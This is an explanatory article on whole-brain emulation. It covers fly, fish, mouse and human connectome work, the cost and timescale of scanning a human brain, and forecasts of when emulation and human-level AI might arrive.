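Eon Systems compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, whose positions reveal most of what the car will do. A fly has more than 1,000 of these neurons, which work in groups, but Eon uses only a handful, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one would affect the body. The model also lacks hunger and other internal states that change how a real fly responds to the same taste. The company accepts that its results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full range of behaviour.

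Neuroscientists doubted that the fly's walking showed anything about its brain. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly. Without more detail from Eon, he added, nobody could tell whether its model was more accurate than a random one. Shiu partly agreed, saying the fly was "not a full blown copy" and "digital twin" might be a better name.

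Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) illustrated the problem in *The digital sphinx* by giving a virtual fly the brain of a worm. They fed signals from the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, then trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs and the combination had no biological meaning. All the learning took place in the artificial network, and they argue that a randomly connected brain would have worked just as well.

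The experiment shows that lifelike movement is poor evidence for a brain model when a trained network controls the legs. This limitation applies to Eon's walking, but much less to the signal path from the taste neurons to MN9, which Shiu and colleagues had already tested against real flies. Eon showed that the parts can run together, but adding the body provides little evidence that the brain model is accurate.

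Newer maps could help replace some of the parts that Eon added. The FlyWire map stops at the neck, so it omits the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which contains the leg motor neurons. A map of a fly's brain and nerve cord together appeared in *Nature* in June 2026, and The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reported that it challenges the idea of centralised control over behaviour. In September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a complete map of a male fly's central nervous system in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, the map has 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

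A model built from these maps might generate leg movements from the fly's own wiring. Its builders would still need to know which muscle each motor neuron controls and what each sensory neuron detects. Brunton and colleagues say that researchers have only partly worked this out.

### Fish and mice

Most wiring maps and activity recordings come from different individual animals, so researchers can't check directly how a given neuron's connections relate to its activity. The zebrafish larva is a promising exception because it is transparent, so its neurons can be filmed in the living animal. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google filmed more than 70,000 neurons in one larva for two hours while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then scanned the same brain with an electron microscope. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a preliminary release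 of the combined data, but the wiring is still being proofread.

The MICrONS consortium recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, then scanned the tissue, which contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, proofreaders had corrected the reconstructions of about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Current American projects aim to map 10 cubic millimetres, 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain.

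Nobody has a wiring map of a whole mouse brain, so modellers have to infer many of the connections. The Swiss Blue Brain Project did this on the largest scale, with rats instead of mice. Its researchers placed model cells according to measured densities and gave them realistic shapes. They then added synapses where branches came close together and removed enough to match the number in real tissue. One of their latest models covers 36 cubic millimetres of cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses.

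The model produced spontaneous activity like that of a living rat and responded realistically, within milliseconds, to simulated whisker movements. It also reproduced the results of experiments in which researchers had silenced particular neurons. But the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that its wiring was realistic only "in the statistical sense". No rat ever had those exact connections, so the model could not contain any rat's memories. Like BAAIWorm, it might also have produced the right activity through the wrong mechanism.

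The Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, originally aimed to simulate a human brain. It did not achieve this, but it produced shared computing tools and detailed brain atlases.

The Allen Institute for Brain Science built a smaller model of mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 detailed neurons surrounded by 179,000 simple ones. The model neurons' responses to moving stripes resembled recordings from real neurons, and independent experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about wiring. A later study found that the electrical currents in the model did not match those in real tissue until researchers adjusted the connections and added feedback from other brain areas. Modellers can use such failures to find details they wrongly left out.

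In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained a deep neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from mice watching videos, and it predicted how neurons would respond to videos the mice had not yet seen. But the network doesn't copy the mouse's wiring, so it is a simulation by the definitions in the 2025 report.

### Human tissue

The largest detailed map of human brain tissue, published by Shapson-Coe and colleagues in 2024, covers about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, less than a millionth of a brain. Surgeons removed the tissue while treating a patient for epilepsy. The images filled 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes), and software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses in them. Experts then needed more than three and a half hours to correct each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells.

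Models of the whole human brain use much coarser data. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. They estimated the connections from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing roughly two million neurons. The model's activity had a correlation of about 0.75 with the blood-flow signal across the cortex in scans of a person looking at pictures.

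This shows that computers can handle a network of that size, although the model ran 65 to 119 times slower than a brain. It doesn't show that the network works like anyone's mind. The scans came from one of the researchers, according to Schons, but they could not reveal the individual connections that hold that person's memories. The model also averaged about 600 synapses per neuron, a tenth to a fifth of the realistic number.

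### Scanning a whole human brain

A proper map would have to follow nerve fibres as thin as 50 nanometres, so a microscope must image the tissue in voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 to 20 nanometres wide. At 10 nanometres, one cubic millimetre contains 10^15 voxels, and a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres contains 1.2 × 10^21.

The fastest electron microscopes scan with 91 beams at once. Allowing for downtime, Zanichelli and colleagues put their speed at 100 to 200 million voxels a second. At the higher figure, one machine covers

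2 × 10^8 voxels per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds per year = 6.3 × 10^15 voxels per year,

or 6.3 cubic millimetres. A human brain would therefore take about 190,000 microscope-years, and finishing in ten years would require 19,000 microscopes. With 20-nanometre voxels the total falls to about 24,000 microscope-years, but the thinnest fibres become harder to trace.

Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that light microscopes, which are cheaper, can scan it. In a 2025 demonstration called LICONN, researchers expanded mouse tissue about 16-fold in each direction and scanned 0.001 cubic millimetres of it in six and a half hours. At that rate, one microscope would scan about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year.

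| | Mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ |
| Electron microscopy, 10 nm voxels | 80 microscope-years | 190,000 microscope-years |
| Expansion microscopy at LICONN's speed | 370 microscope-years | 890,000 microscope-years |
| Proofreading with the best current software | 3,700 working years | 9 million working years |

LICONN used a standard laboratory microscope, so it could be made much faster. Another light microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels a second and costs $175,000 to $250,000, but its images are far too coarse to trace every neuron. Nobody has built a microscope that combines ExA-SPIM's speed with LICONN's resolution, but a single one would take about 16,000 years to image a human brain for each colour of stain.

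### What it would cost

According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated in 2023 that mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. It expected the work to take up to 17 years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so at the same prices, imaging would cost $480 billion to $720 billion and proofreading $17 trillion to $50 trillion.

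Proofreading takes so long because small errors have large effects. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images taken 20 nanometres apart, and a mistake in any of them can cut it in two or join it to the wrong cell. Correcting a fly neuron took an average of 19 minutes in the FlyWire project. For one common type of mouse neuron, correcting just the local branches of its axon can take 40 hours.

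Google's PATHFINDER software, released in 2025, proposes many ways of joining fragments and uses a neural network to judge which results look like real neurons. In tests on high-quality images, it made proofreading 84 times faster, reaching 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. The working years in the table assume this speed and 2,000 hours of work a year. If the gain holds for whole brains, the Wellcome estimate for proofreading a mouse brain would fall to between $83 million and $250 million, similar to the cost of imaging. Proofreading a human brain would still cost $200 billion to $600 billion.

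Schons is more optimistic. He thinks PATHFINDER, expansion microscopy and protein barcodes together make a mouse map possible in about five years for $100 million. Barcodes are combinations of proteins that give each neuron its own identity, so software can match fragments of the same cell across a gap. He multiplies the cost by 1,000 to get about $100 billion for the first human map. But imaging costs depend on volume, and scaling by volume, a factor of 2,400, gives $240 billion. Barcodes would also be hard to use in people, because viruses must carry the genes for them into living neurons. The best current injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20 percent of brain cells.

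### What AI can speed up

AI can help most with the computational stages. Besides tracing and proofreading neurons, it can align neighbouring images and compress the data. An uncompressed scan of a human brain would fill about 2.4 zettabytes, or 15 percent of the world's estimated storage capacity in 2025. One compression method makes such images up to 128 times smaller without spoiling the tracing, which could shrink the scan to about 19 exabytes. The LICONN team also trained a network to predict the locations of certain synaptic proteins from the shape of the tissue, which could reduce the number of stains needed.

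The remaining stages are physical. Technicians have to preserve the brain soon after death, cut it with almost no loss, stain or expand it, and image every part under a microscope. A human brain expanded 16-fold in each direction would fill about 4,900 litres. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it has sped up proofreading, because chemistry and physics determine how long these steps take. AI might help design better microscopes and robots, but people would still have to build them and test them on tissue. Buying more machines would shorten the project without making it much cheaper.

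A finished scan would still lack recordings of the living brain. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can pick out single neurons only to a depth of about 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and electrodes damage the tissue they enter. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no way to record all the neurons in a mouse, let alone a person. Researchers would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules, using rules learned from animals such as the zebrafish larva. AI may be good at finding these rules, but it must be trained on recordings and wiring data from the same animals, and few such datasets exist.

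Schons therefore expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, which would make them species-generic emulations and not uploads.

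## When emulation might arrive, and whether AI comes first

Published dates for the first emulation of a human brain range from the late 2030s to the 2120s. The forecasters used different methods. Some also assumed that emulation is possible and estimated only when it would happen, while others allowed the answer "never".

### Sandberg's model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, made the most explicit forecast. A Monte Carlo model handles uncertain quantities by picking a random value for each one, calculating the result, and repeating this many times. Sandberg assumed that an emulation would need enough computing power at a price some project could pay, a way to scan a human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. His program generated 100,000 scenarios, following these steps for each:

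1. Pick a level of detail from the roadmap's scale, usually close to level 5, which tracks voltages and ion channels. This determines the computing power C that the emulation needs.
2. Pick a computing budget B between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Pick a future path for M(t), the computing power that one dollar buys in year t. The program takes a random sample of historical data on computers and fits an S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then levels off. Hardware arrives in the first year when M(t) × B is at least C.
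4. Pick a year within the next 30 in which serious work on whole-brain scanning begins. Scanning succeeds after a further delay, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10 years.
5. Pick a delay for neuroscience, counted from the same starting year but with a standard deviation of 30 years.
6. Take the latest of the three dates as the arrival of emulation: T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

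How soon a project could run an emulation depends heavily on its budget. A level 5 emulation needs 10^22 FLOP/s, so a project with $1 billion has to wait until a dollar buys 10^13 FLOP/s, while one with $1 million has to wait until a dollar buys 10^16 FLOP/s. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, the $1 million project would wait about 20 years longer.

Among the scenarios that ended in an emulation, the median arrival date was 2064. Emulation arrived before 2053 in a quarter of them, after 2080 in another quarter, and before 2040 in only 2.4 percent. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent.

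These dates leave out the 20 percent of scenarios in which computing power levelled off too soon. If those are counted as failures, the date by which half of all scenarios had succeeded falls between 2064 and 2080. Every scenario also assumes that emulation is possible. If brains are not computable, or if no scan can capture what matters, emulation will never arrive, and Sandberg saw no way to estimate the probability of that.

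He advised readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", because the inputs were largely his own guesses. Even computing power per dollar, the input with the most data behind it, varies by a factor of about 10^37 across the middle 90 percent of his scenarios for 2100.

Sandberg also ran the model with older data on computers, which made the typical forecast of computing power per dollar in 2100 about a trillion times lower. With these data, 51 percent of scenarios never reached emulation. The median date for the rest was slightly earlier, at 2059, probably in part because scenarios with slow hardware tended to drop out instead of arriving late. Neuroscience became the most common bottleneck, at 51 percent, and hardware fell to 32 percent. The median date was therefore fairly stable, but the model gives little guidance about what will delay emulation.

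The bottleneck affects how much warning people would get. If it is hardware, researchers will already have emulated small animals, and it will be clear that a human emulation needs only bigger computers. If it is neuroscience, success could come suddenly after decades of apparent stagnation, when computers are already powerful enough to run many copies of the emulation.

Developments since 2014 suggest that neuroscience and scanning are the bottlenecks. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the 2025 report, names a lack of good experimental data as the main barrier to better models, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Sandberg's view of scanning now looks optimistic. He compared it to sequencing the human genome, which took about a decade, and he set no limit on its cost. At current speeds, scanning one human brain would take tens or hundreds of thousands of microscope-years.

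### Schons's estimates

Schons bases his forecasts on the falling price of brain mapping and on conversations with dozens of specialists. In the 2025 summary, the cost of a wiring map falls from about $16,000 per neuron in 1986 towards a forecast $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $86 billion. The summary gives no year for a human emulation.

In 2026 Schons estimated that, given about $100 million, researchers could build an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval fish, within three to eight years. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

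He calls these figures optimistic and says costs could easily be ten times higher. A mouse emulation could take ten years longer and a human one 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it as late as the 2090s. His budget for a human emulation is lower than the $100 billion he estimates for the first human wiring map alone, so he presumably expects prices to keep falling. His date is for emulating a generic human brain, and he considers uploading a particular person even more speculative.

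### What neuroscientists expect

Neuroscientists as a group expect a much longer wait. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024. It drew 33 from a list of researchers who study the physical basis of memory and 279 from abstracts from a computational neuroscience conference. The survey described an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causes so closely that their behaviour is indistinguishable.

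Participants then estimated when "there will have existed a whole brain emulation" of a single roundworm, mouse or human. For each species, they gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident. The median answers were:

| Species | 10 percent confident | 50 percent confident | 90 percent confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
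| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The date for human emulation is imprecise because participants had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150. An answer of 2125 could stand for anything from about 2110 to 2137. They could also answer "never", and about a tenth of them gave human emulation less than a 10 percent chance of ever happening.

Only 12 percent of the memory researchers and 7 percent of the conference group replied. People who find emulation exciting might have been more likely to reply, but the invitation described the survey only as being about the neuroscience of memory. Some participants said they were unsure what counted as an emulation.

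The definition may explain part of the gap between these answers and Schons's. He thinks a fly or fish emulation is possible by 2034, while the median neuroscientist doesn't expect an emulation of a worm with 302 neurons until 2045. A model whose behaviour nobody can distinguish from a living worm's would have to sleep, learn and search for food, which no existing worm model does. Schons also gives the dates he thinks a well-funded programme could achieve, whereas the neuroscientists predicted what will happen with the funding they expected.

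Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked whether a preserved brain could ever yield an emulation with the original animal's long-term memories. The median probability was 62 percent if researchers had recorded the activity of that animal's own brain cells beforehand, and 40 percent if they had recordings only from other members of its species. The second case is closer to that of a person hoping to be uploaded, because nobody knows how to record every neuron in a human brain.

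### Other forecasts of emulation

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 people with expertise in areas such as AI, philosophy and forecasting about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The participants thought brain simulations were the type most likely to be capable of experience in principle, with a median probability of 88 percent, compared with 70 percent for machine-learned systems. But they gave brain simulations only a 15 percent chance of being the first digital minds created, compared with 50 percent for machine-learned systems.

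This forecast is about consciousness, so it doesn't directly answer whether emulation will come before human-level AI. If machine-learned systems never become conscious, an emulation could arrive long after them and still be the first digital mind. A more relevant figure is the median probability of 27.5 percent that a digital mind of any kind will precede human-level AI, though an emulated person would be only one way for that to happen. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

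Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on future technology, gave one of the earliest dates. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he extended trends in computing and brain scanning and concluded that uploading would succeed by the end of the 2030s. He expected human-level AI earlier, in 2029. Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* instead describes a world in which emulations arrive within roughly a century, before anyone has built human-level AI by other means.

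| Forecaster | Date made | Method | Forecast for a human brain | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Trends in computing and scanning | End of the 2030s | The trends continue |
| Sandberg | 2014 | Monte Carlo model | Median 2064, quartiles 2053 and 2080 | Emulation is feasible and computing becomes cheap enough |
| Hanson | 2016 | Scenario in a book | Within roughly a century | Other human-level AI does not come first |
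| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 2024 | Survey of 312 neuroscientists | Median 2125 | None, and "never" was a possible answer |
| Caviola and Saad | Early 2025 | Survey of 67 experts | No date; 15 percent chance of being the first digital mind | Covers only systems with subjective experience |
| *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* | 2025 | Trend in mapping costs | No date; about $1 per neuron by 2030 | Costs keep falling |
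| Schons | 2026 | Expert conversations and trends | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Success with a small animal, then tens of billions of dollars |

### Forecasts for human-level AI

Forecasters usually call human-level AI "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), and their dates depend heavily on how they define it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the American research organisation RAND, compares the main forecasting methods. As of early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The 2023 survey also put the full automation of human labour at 2116. The 69-year difference comes largely from the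 wording, although automating all labour also requires businesses to adopt the technology.

A more recent survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), gives a similar date for a demanding standard. It was answered in April and May 2026, and it defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If so, the median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, said 2047.

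The panel may have been too cautious. Its experts predicted that by the end of 2026, the best AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. In May, while the survey was still open, Anthropic's Mythos model tested at 3.1 hours.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects much faster progress. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

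Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, and they projected several trends forward. A straight-line projection of AI's skill at choosing research directions reaches the superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Projecting research staff's own estimates of how much AI multiplies their work gives mid-2028.

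These forecasts can change quickly. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was below 4 percent in the group's most aggressive forecast. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), several of the group's members moved their dates later during 2025, and two of them moved theirs earlier again in 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes other forecasters who shortened their estimates after METR's report, but notes that many sceptics remain.

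Most pairings of these forecasts put AI first. Kurzweil's date for emulation, the end of the 2030s, and Schons's, the late 2040s, both fall before the expert panel's median of 2050 for AGI. But Kurzweil expected human-level AI about ten years before uploading. Schons's date assumes that the work goes well, and a species-generic emulation would probably not meet the panel's definition of AGI. It would think like an ordinary person, whereas the panel's AGI has to outperform strong professionals in every field at a limited cost. The panel's date for AI would presumably be earlier under a lower standard, such as matching an average office worker.

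### Aircraft, birds and investors

Tyler points out that engineers learned to fly without copying birds, which is one reason to expect AI before emulation. He lists many similar cases: water filters don't copy kidneys, the Hoover Dam doesn't copy a beaver dam, and people don't dig tunnels the way moles do. He accepts that the brain can give AI designers useful clues, and objects only to the idea that a detailed copy of it will work before anything else does.

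In each of these examples, engineers wanted a single function of the organism and could ignore the rest. An airliner carries more than any bird, but it can't land on a branch, find its own food or reproduce. The comparison is therefore weak for someone who wants to preserve a particular person's memories, which no alternative design would contain.

Engineers do copy nature when designing a substitute is harder. Schons points out that many drugs and materials were borrowed from nature. Hanson expected intelligence, too, to be easier to copy than to design, but machine learning has since provided a substitute.

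Tyler also argued on economic grounds that the organisations best able to pay for intelligent machines, such as search companies and hedge funds, mostly want very large systems that do things people can't, rather than one human-sized mind. He added that an emulation is hard to fund because it has no applications until it works. This overstates the case a little, since wiring maps and partial models already help researchers study the brain, and Schons hopes they will use better ones to try out experiments before running them on animals. But few companies would pay for these uses, whereas AI developers have sold each generation of models and spent the money on the next.

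Brain emulation has far fewer resources than AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it worldwide. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 analysis, puts spending on emulation at perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey said current investment had influenced their answers more than their views about which systems could be conscious did. Some added that the Human Brain Project's failure to reach its original goal had made further funding less likely.

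### Brain-like AI from partial knowledge

Emulation research could also lead to better AI before it leads to an emulation. Some features of the brain are much easier to measure than others, so researchers will probably learn what an emulation requires in stages, and AI developers could use some of that knowledge without having all of it. For example, if neuroscientists discovered the rule that lets a child learn a new word from two or three examples, a developer could build it into an artificial network and train the network on text, even if the microscopes needed for emulation didn't exist yet.

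Emulation researchers might do much the same. When they lack a measurement, they can train the model until it performs well, as BAAIWorm's developers did with its synapses. But many rules can produce good performance, and training won't necessarily find the ones a brain uses. A project that filled enough gaps this way could end up with a capable machine whose mind worked quite differently from a person's.

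The argument conflicts with non-organicism, the assumption that builders can copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. If that assumption is right, a half-finished copy may contain little that an AI designer can use. A list of ion channels and a million measured synapses doesn't explain why the arrangement works. Shiu's fly model reproduces a feeding reflex, but nobody has to understand the reflex in general terms to run the model, and an AI company would have little use for it.

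Update rules are the most likely exception. The same rule applies to a great many synapses, and it concerns learning, which AI developers want to improve. But AI reached its current abilities with little help from detailed brain data, so a new biological rule might add less now than it would have in 1994. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates very roughly that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring human-level AI forward by about a day. Partial knowledge of the brain could still produce brain-like AI, but at present AI doesn't seem to need that knowledge to arrive before emulation.

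### Emulation after human-level AI

Emulation may arrive sooner than the long forecasts suggest if human-level AI arrives soon. A neuroscientist who answered 2125 may have been imagining a century of ordinary research. Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey expected advanced AI to speed up emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that emulation would take at least about a year after AGI, even if superintelligent AI did all the thinking.

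The year consists mostly of physical work, much of it in sequence:

1. Researchers, or AI systems directing laboratories, have to learn the update rules. One way is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, preserve them at chosen moments and measure their molecules. The neurons take one to three months to mature. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many the task requires. Detailed simulations of synapses might replace some of the experiments.
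2. They have to test the whole process on at least one mouse brain. A scan destroys the brain, so if it misses an important molecule in a person, nobody can go back for it. Even with a cycle of only two months for each round of tests and improvements, this adds several months.
3. They have to scan the human brain. Preserving, expanding and staining the tissue takes several weeks at the very least. Finishing the imaging within a year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that nobody has yet built, and at the peak up to 4,000 workers or equivalent robots.

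The process might take about six months if everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion. According to the analysis, over a year is more realistic, and a careful team might want to test the process on monkeys before a person.

The figure is best read as a lower limit. It relies on rough calculations, many of them made with an AI system's help, and on a microscope that exists only as a proposal. An emulation's memory and personality would also be hard to test in a few months. Errors in the update rules might take a year to show, and the only way to notice them sooner would be to run the emulation faster than a living brain.

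Schons is more sceptical about the benefits of AI because he doubts that its gains will multiply through a process with dozens of interdependent steps, and because specialists learn much of the laboratory work through years of practice. His estimates run to decades partly because he assumes AI tools and budgets closer to today's, while the one-year estimate assumes superintelligence and a rapid build-up of factories and laboratories.

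If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027 and 2028, a human emulation might therefore be possible around 2030, far earlier than neuroscientists expect. Faster AI progress would bring both dates forward, but emulation would still come after AI. By then, employers would have little reason to pay for an emulation, and most demand would probably come from people who want to be uploaded or scientists who study the brain.

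### What could put emulation first

A long halt to AI development could let emulation arrive before human-level AI. Such a halt is no longer far-fetched, since Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants thought emulation could come first only if countries agreed to stop machine-learned systems from reaching human level.

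The halt would have to last a long time. As an illustration, if an agreement had a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting until 2048, close to Schons's optimistic date, would be 0.95^22, or about 32 percent. Its chance of lasting until 2064, Sandberg's median, would be 0.95^38, or about 14 percent. Governments could improve these odds by funding emulation heavily during the halt, so that it could end sooner.

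They would also have to write the agreement so that it didn't stop emulation. Researchers depend on AI software to trace neurons, and a model of a human brain needs the kind of large computing cluster that a halt might restrict. A ban on creating conscious machines would probably cover emulations directly. When Caviola and Saad asked about a moratorium on digital minds until 2040, respondents were divided but leaned slightly in favour. The 2026 analysis gives about a 1 percent chance that the world agrees on a halt and emulations turn out to be useful for making AI safer.

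Emulation could also come first if AI progress stalled without any agreement. The expert panel's answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance that AGI, by the panel's strict definition, will not exist by 2065. That figure adds the 20 percent chance that AGI won't arrive this century to the 20 percent chance that it will arrive this century but after 2065. Sandberg's median date for a successful emulation is 2064. But the panel answered before METR's report on faster progress, and Sandberg's date applies only if emulation is feasible.

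Large funding alone would probably not be enough. A budget like the AI industry's could pay for thousands of microscopes and mapping several species at once, and it might bring Schons's dates forward by many years. It could do much less to speed up work that has to happen in sequence, such as growing neurons, discovering update rules and testing an emulated mouse against a living one. If the AI Futures Project's forecast is correct, researchers would have about a year to finish all of this, starting without a complete emulation of even a worm.

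## How forecasters turned brain estimates into dates for AI

Forecasters have also used facts about the brain to predict when AI will reach human level without emulating a brain. The brain is the only known physical system with human-level intelligence, so its size and activity may indicate how much computation intelligence requires. Forecasters have made these predictions in three ways, which are easy to confuse because they often appear together.

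### Three inferences

One inference treats the date of emulation as a latest date for human-level AI. A working species-generic emulation would itself be human-level AI, so any other method can only bring the date forward:

T_AI = min(T_emulation, T_other) ≤ T_emulation

Sandberg's median date for emulation was 2064, provided emulation is feasible and computing becomes cheap enough. Under the same conditions, anyone who accepts that forecast should give at least an even chance that human-level AI of some kind, brain-like or not, will arrive by then.

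Forecasters also use the computing power needed to simulate a brain as an estimate of the computing power needed to run human-level AI. If a computer with a certain number of FLOP/s can run a model that does everything a brain does, that many FLOP/s are enough for human-level intelligence, given the right program. Forecasters then extend the trend in computer prices to estimate when such a machine will be affordable. This dates only the hardware, so they need a separate reason to expect the program by then.

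The remaining inference uses the brain's useful computation to estimate how much computation it would take to train AI. In training, a computer adjusts the connection strengths of an artificial neural network using a vast number of examples. A forecaster can suppose that a human-level network would do about as much computation per second as a brain, then work out how many FLOP it would take to train one. Because training produces the program, this approach suggests where the software could come from without anyone scanning a brain, a question that hardware forecasts leave open.

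### Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that did similar work. His 1998 essay *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* reasoned as follows:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second.
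2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. He expected the programs to follow because AI had tended to improve as researchers got faster computers. He estimated how much computing power an efficient program would need to do what nervous tissue does, so his method ignores most of the biology inside each cell.

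Nick Bostrom's 1998 paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* estimated the brain's computing power by counting its signals. Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, which gives roughly 10^17 operations per second. He used Moravec's figure of 10^14 as the low end of the range. If computers kept improving at their usual pace, they would reach the low end between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024.

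Bostrom also suggested that the program might come from neuroscience. Neuroscientists would discover the brain's general layout and learning rules, and a network built on those principles could learn from experience, much as a child does. This requires much less knowledge of the brain than an upload, which requires recording one person's synapses. He concluded that there was a good case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the 21st century.

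Kurzweil used separate estimates of the computing power needed for AI and for uploading. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated that 10^16 calculations per second would reproduce the brain's functions, and that a $1,000 computer would reach this speed around 2020. He thought uploading a particular person would take about 10^19 calculations per second, because the model would have to simulate individual neurons and their parts. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 relied on the lower figure and on his expectation that researchers would by then have worked out how the brain's regions operate.

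### Carlsmith's estimate

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, made the most thorough estimate of this kind in his 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s was needed at less than 10 percent.

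Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a blog post reviewing the forecast that Open Philanthropy built on this work, gives the core calculation. A brain has about 10^15 synapses, each passes on a signal about once a second, and handling a signal takes about one FLOP, for a total of about 10^15 FLOP/s. Carlsmith's range for this method was 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The low end assumes fewer synapses and less frequent signals, and the high end allows 100 FLOP for each signal. He also compared the brain with artificial vision systems and considered the physical limits on what a brain could compute with the energy it uses.

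His central figure is far below the estimates for detailed emulations. The more detailed human model in the 2025 report needs about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and level 5 of the 2008 roadmap needs 10^22.

Much of the gap comes from how often the computer updates each synapse. A conventional simulation updates synapses constantly and uses about 100,000 FLOP/s for each one. Carlsmith's central case uses one FLOP/s per synapse because the computer does nothing between signals. An event-driven emulation saves computation in a similar way, and the 2025 figures for this kind of emulation, scaled up from the mouse, overlap with the top of Carlsmith's range.

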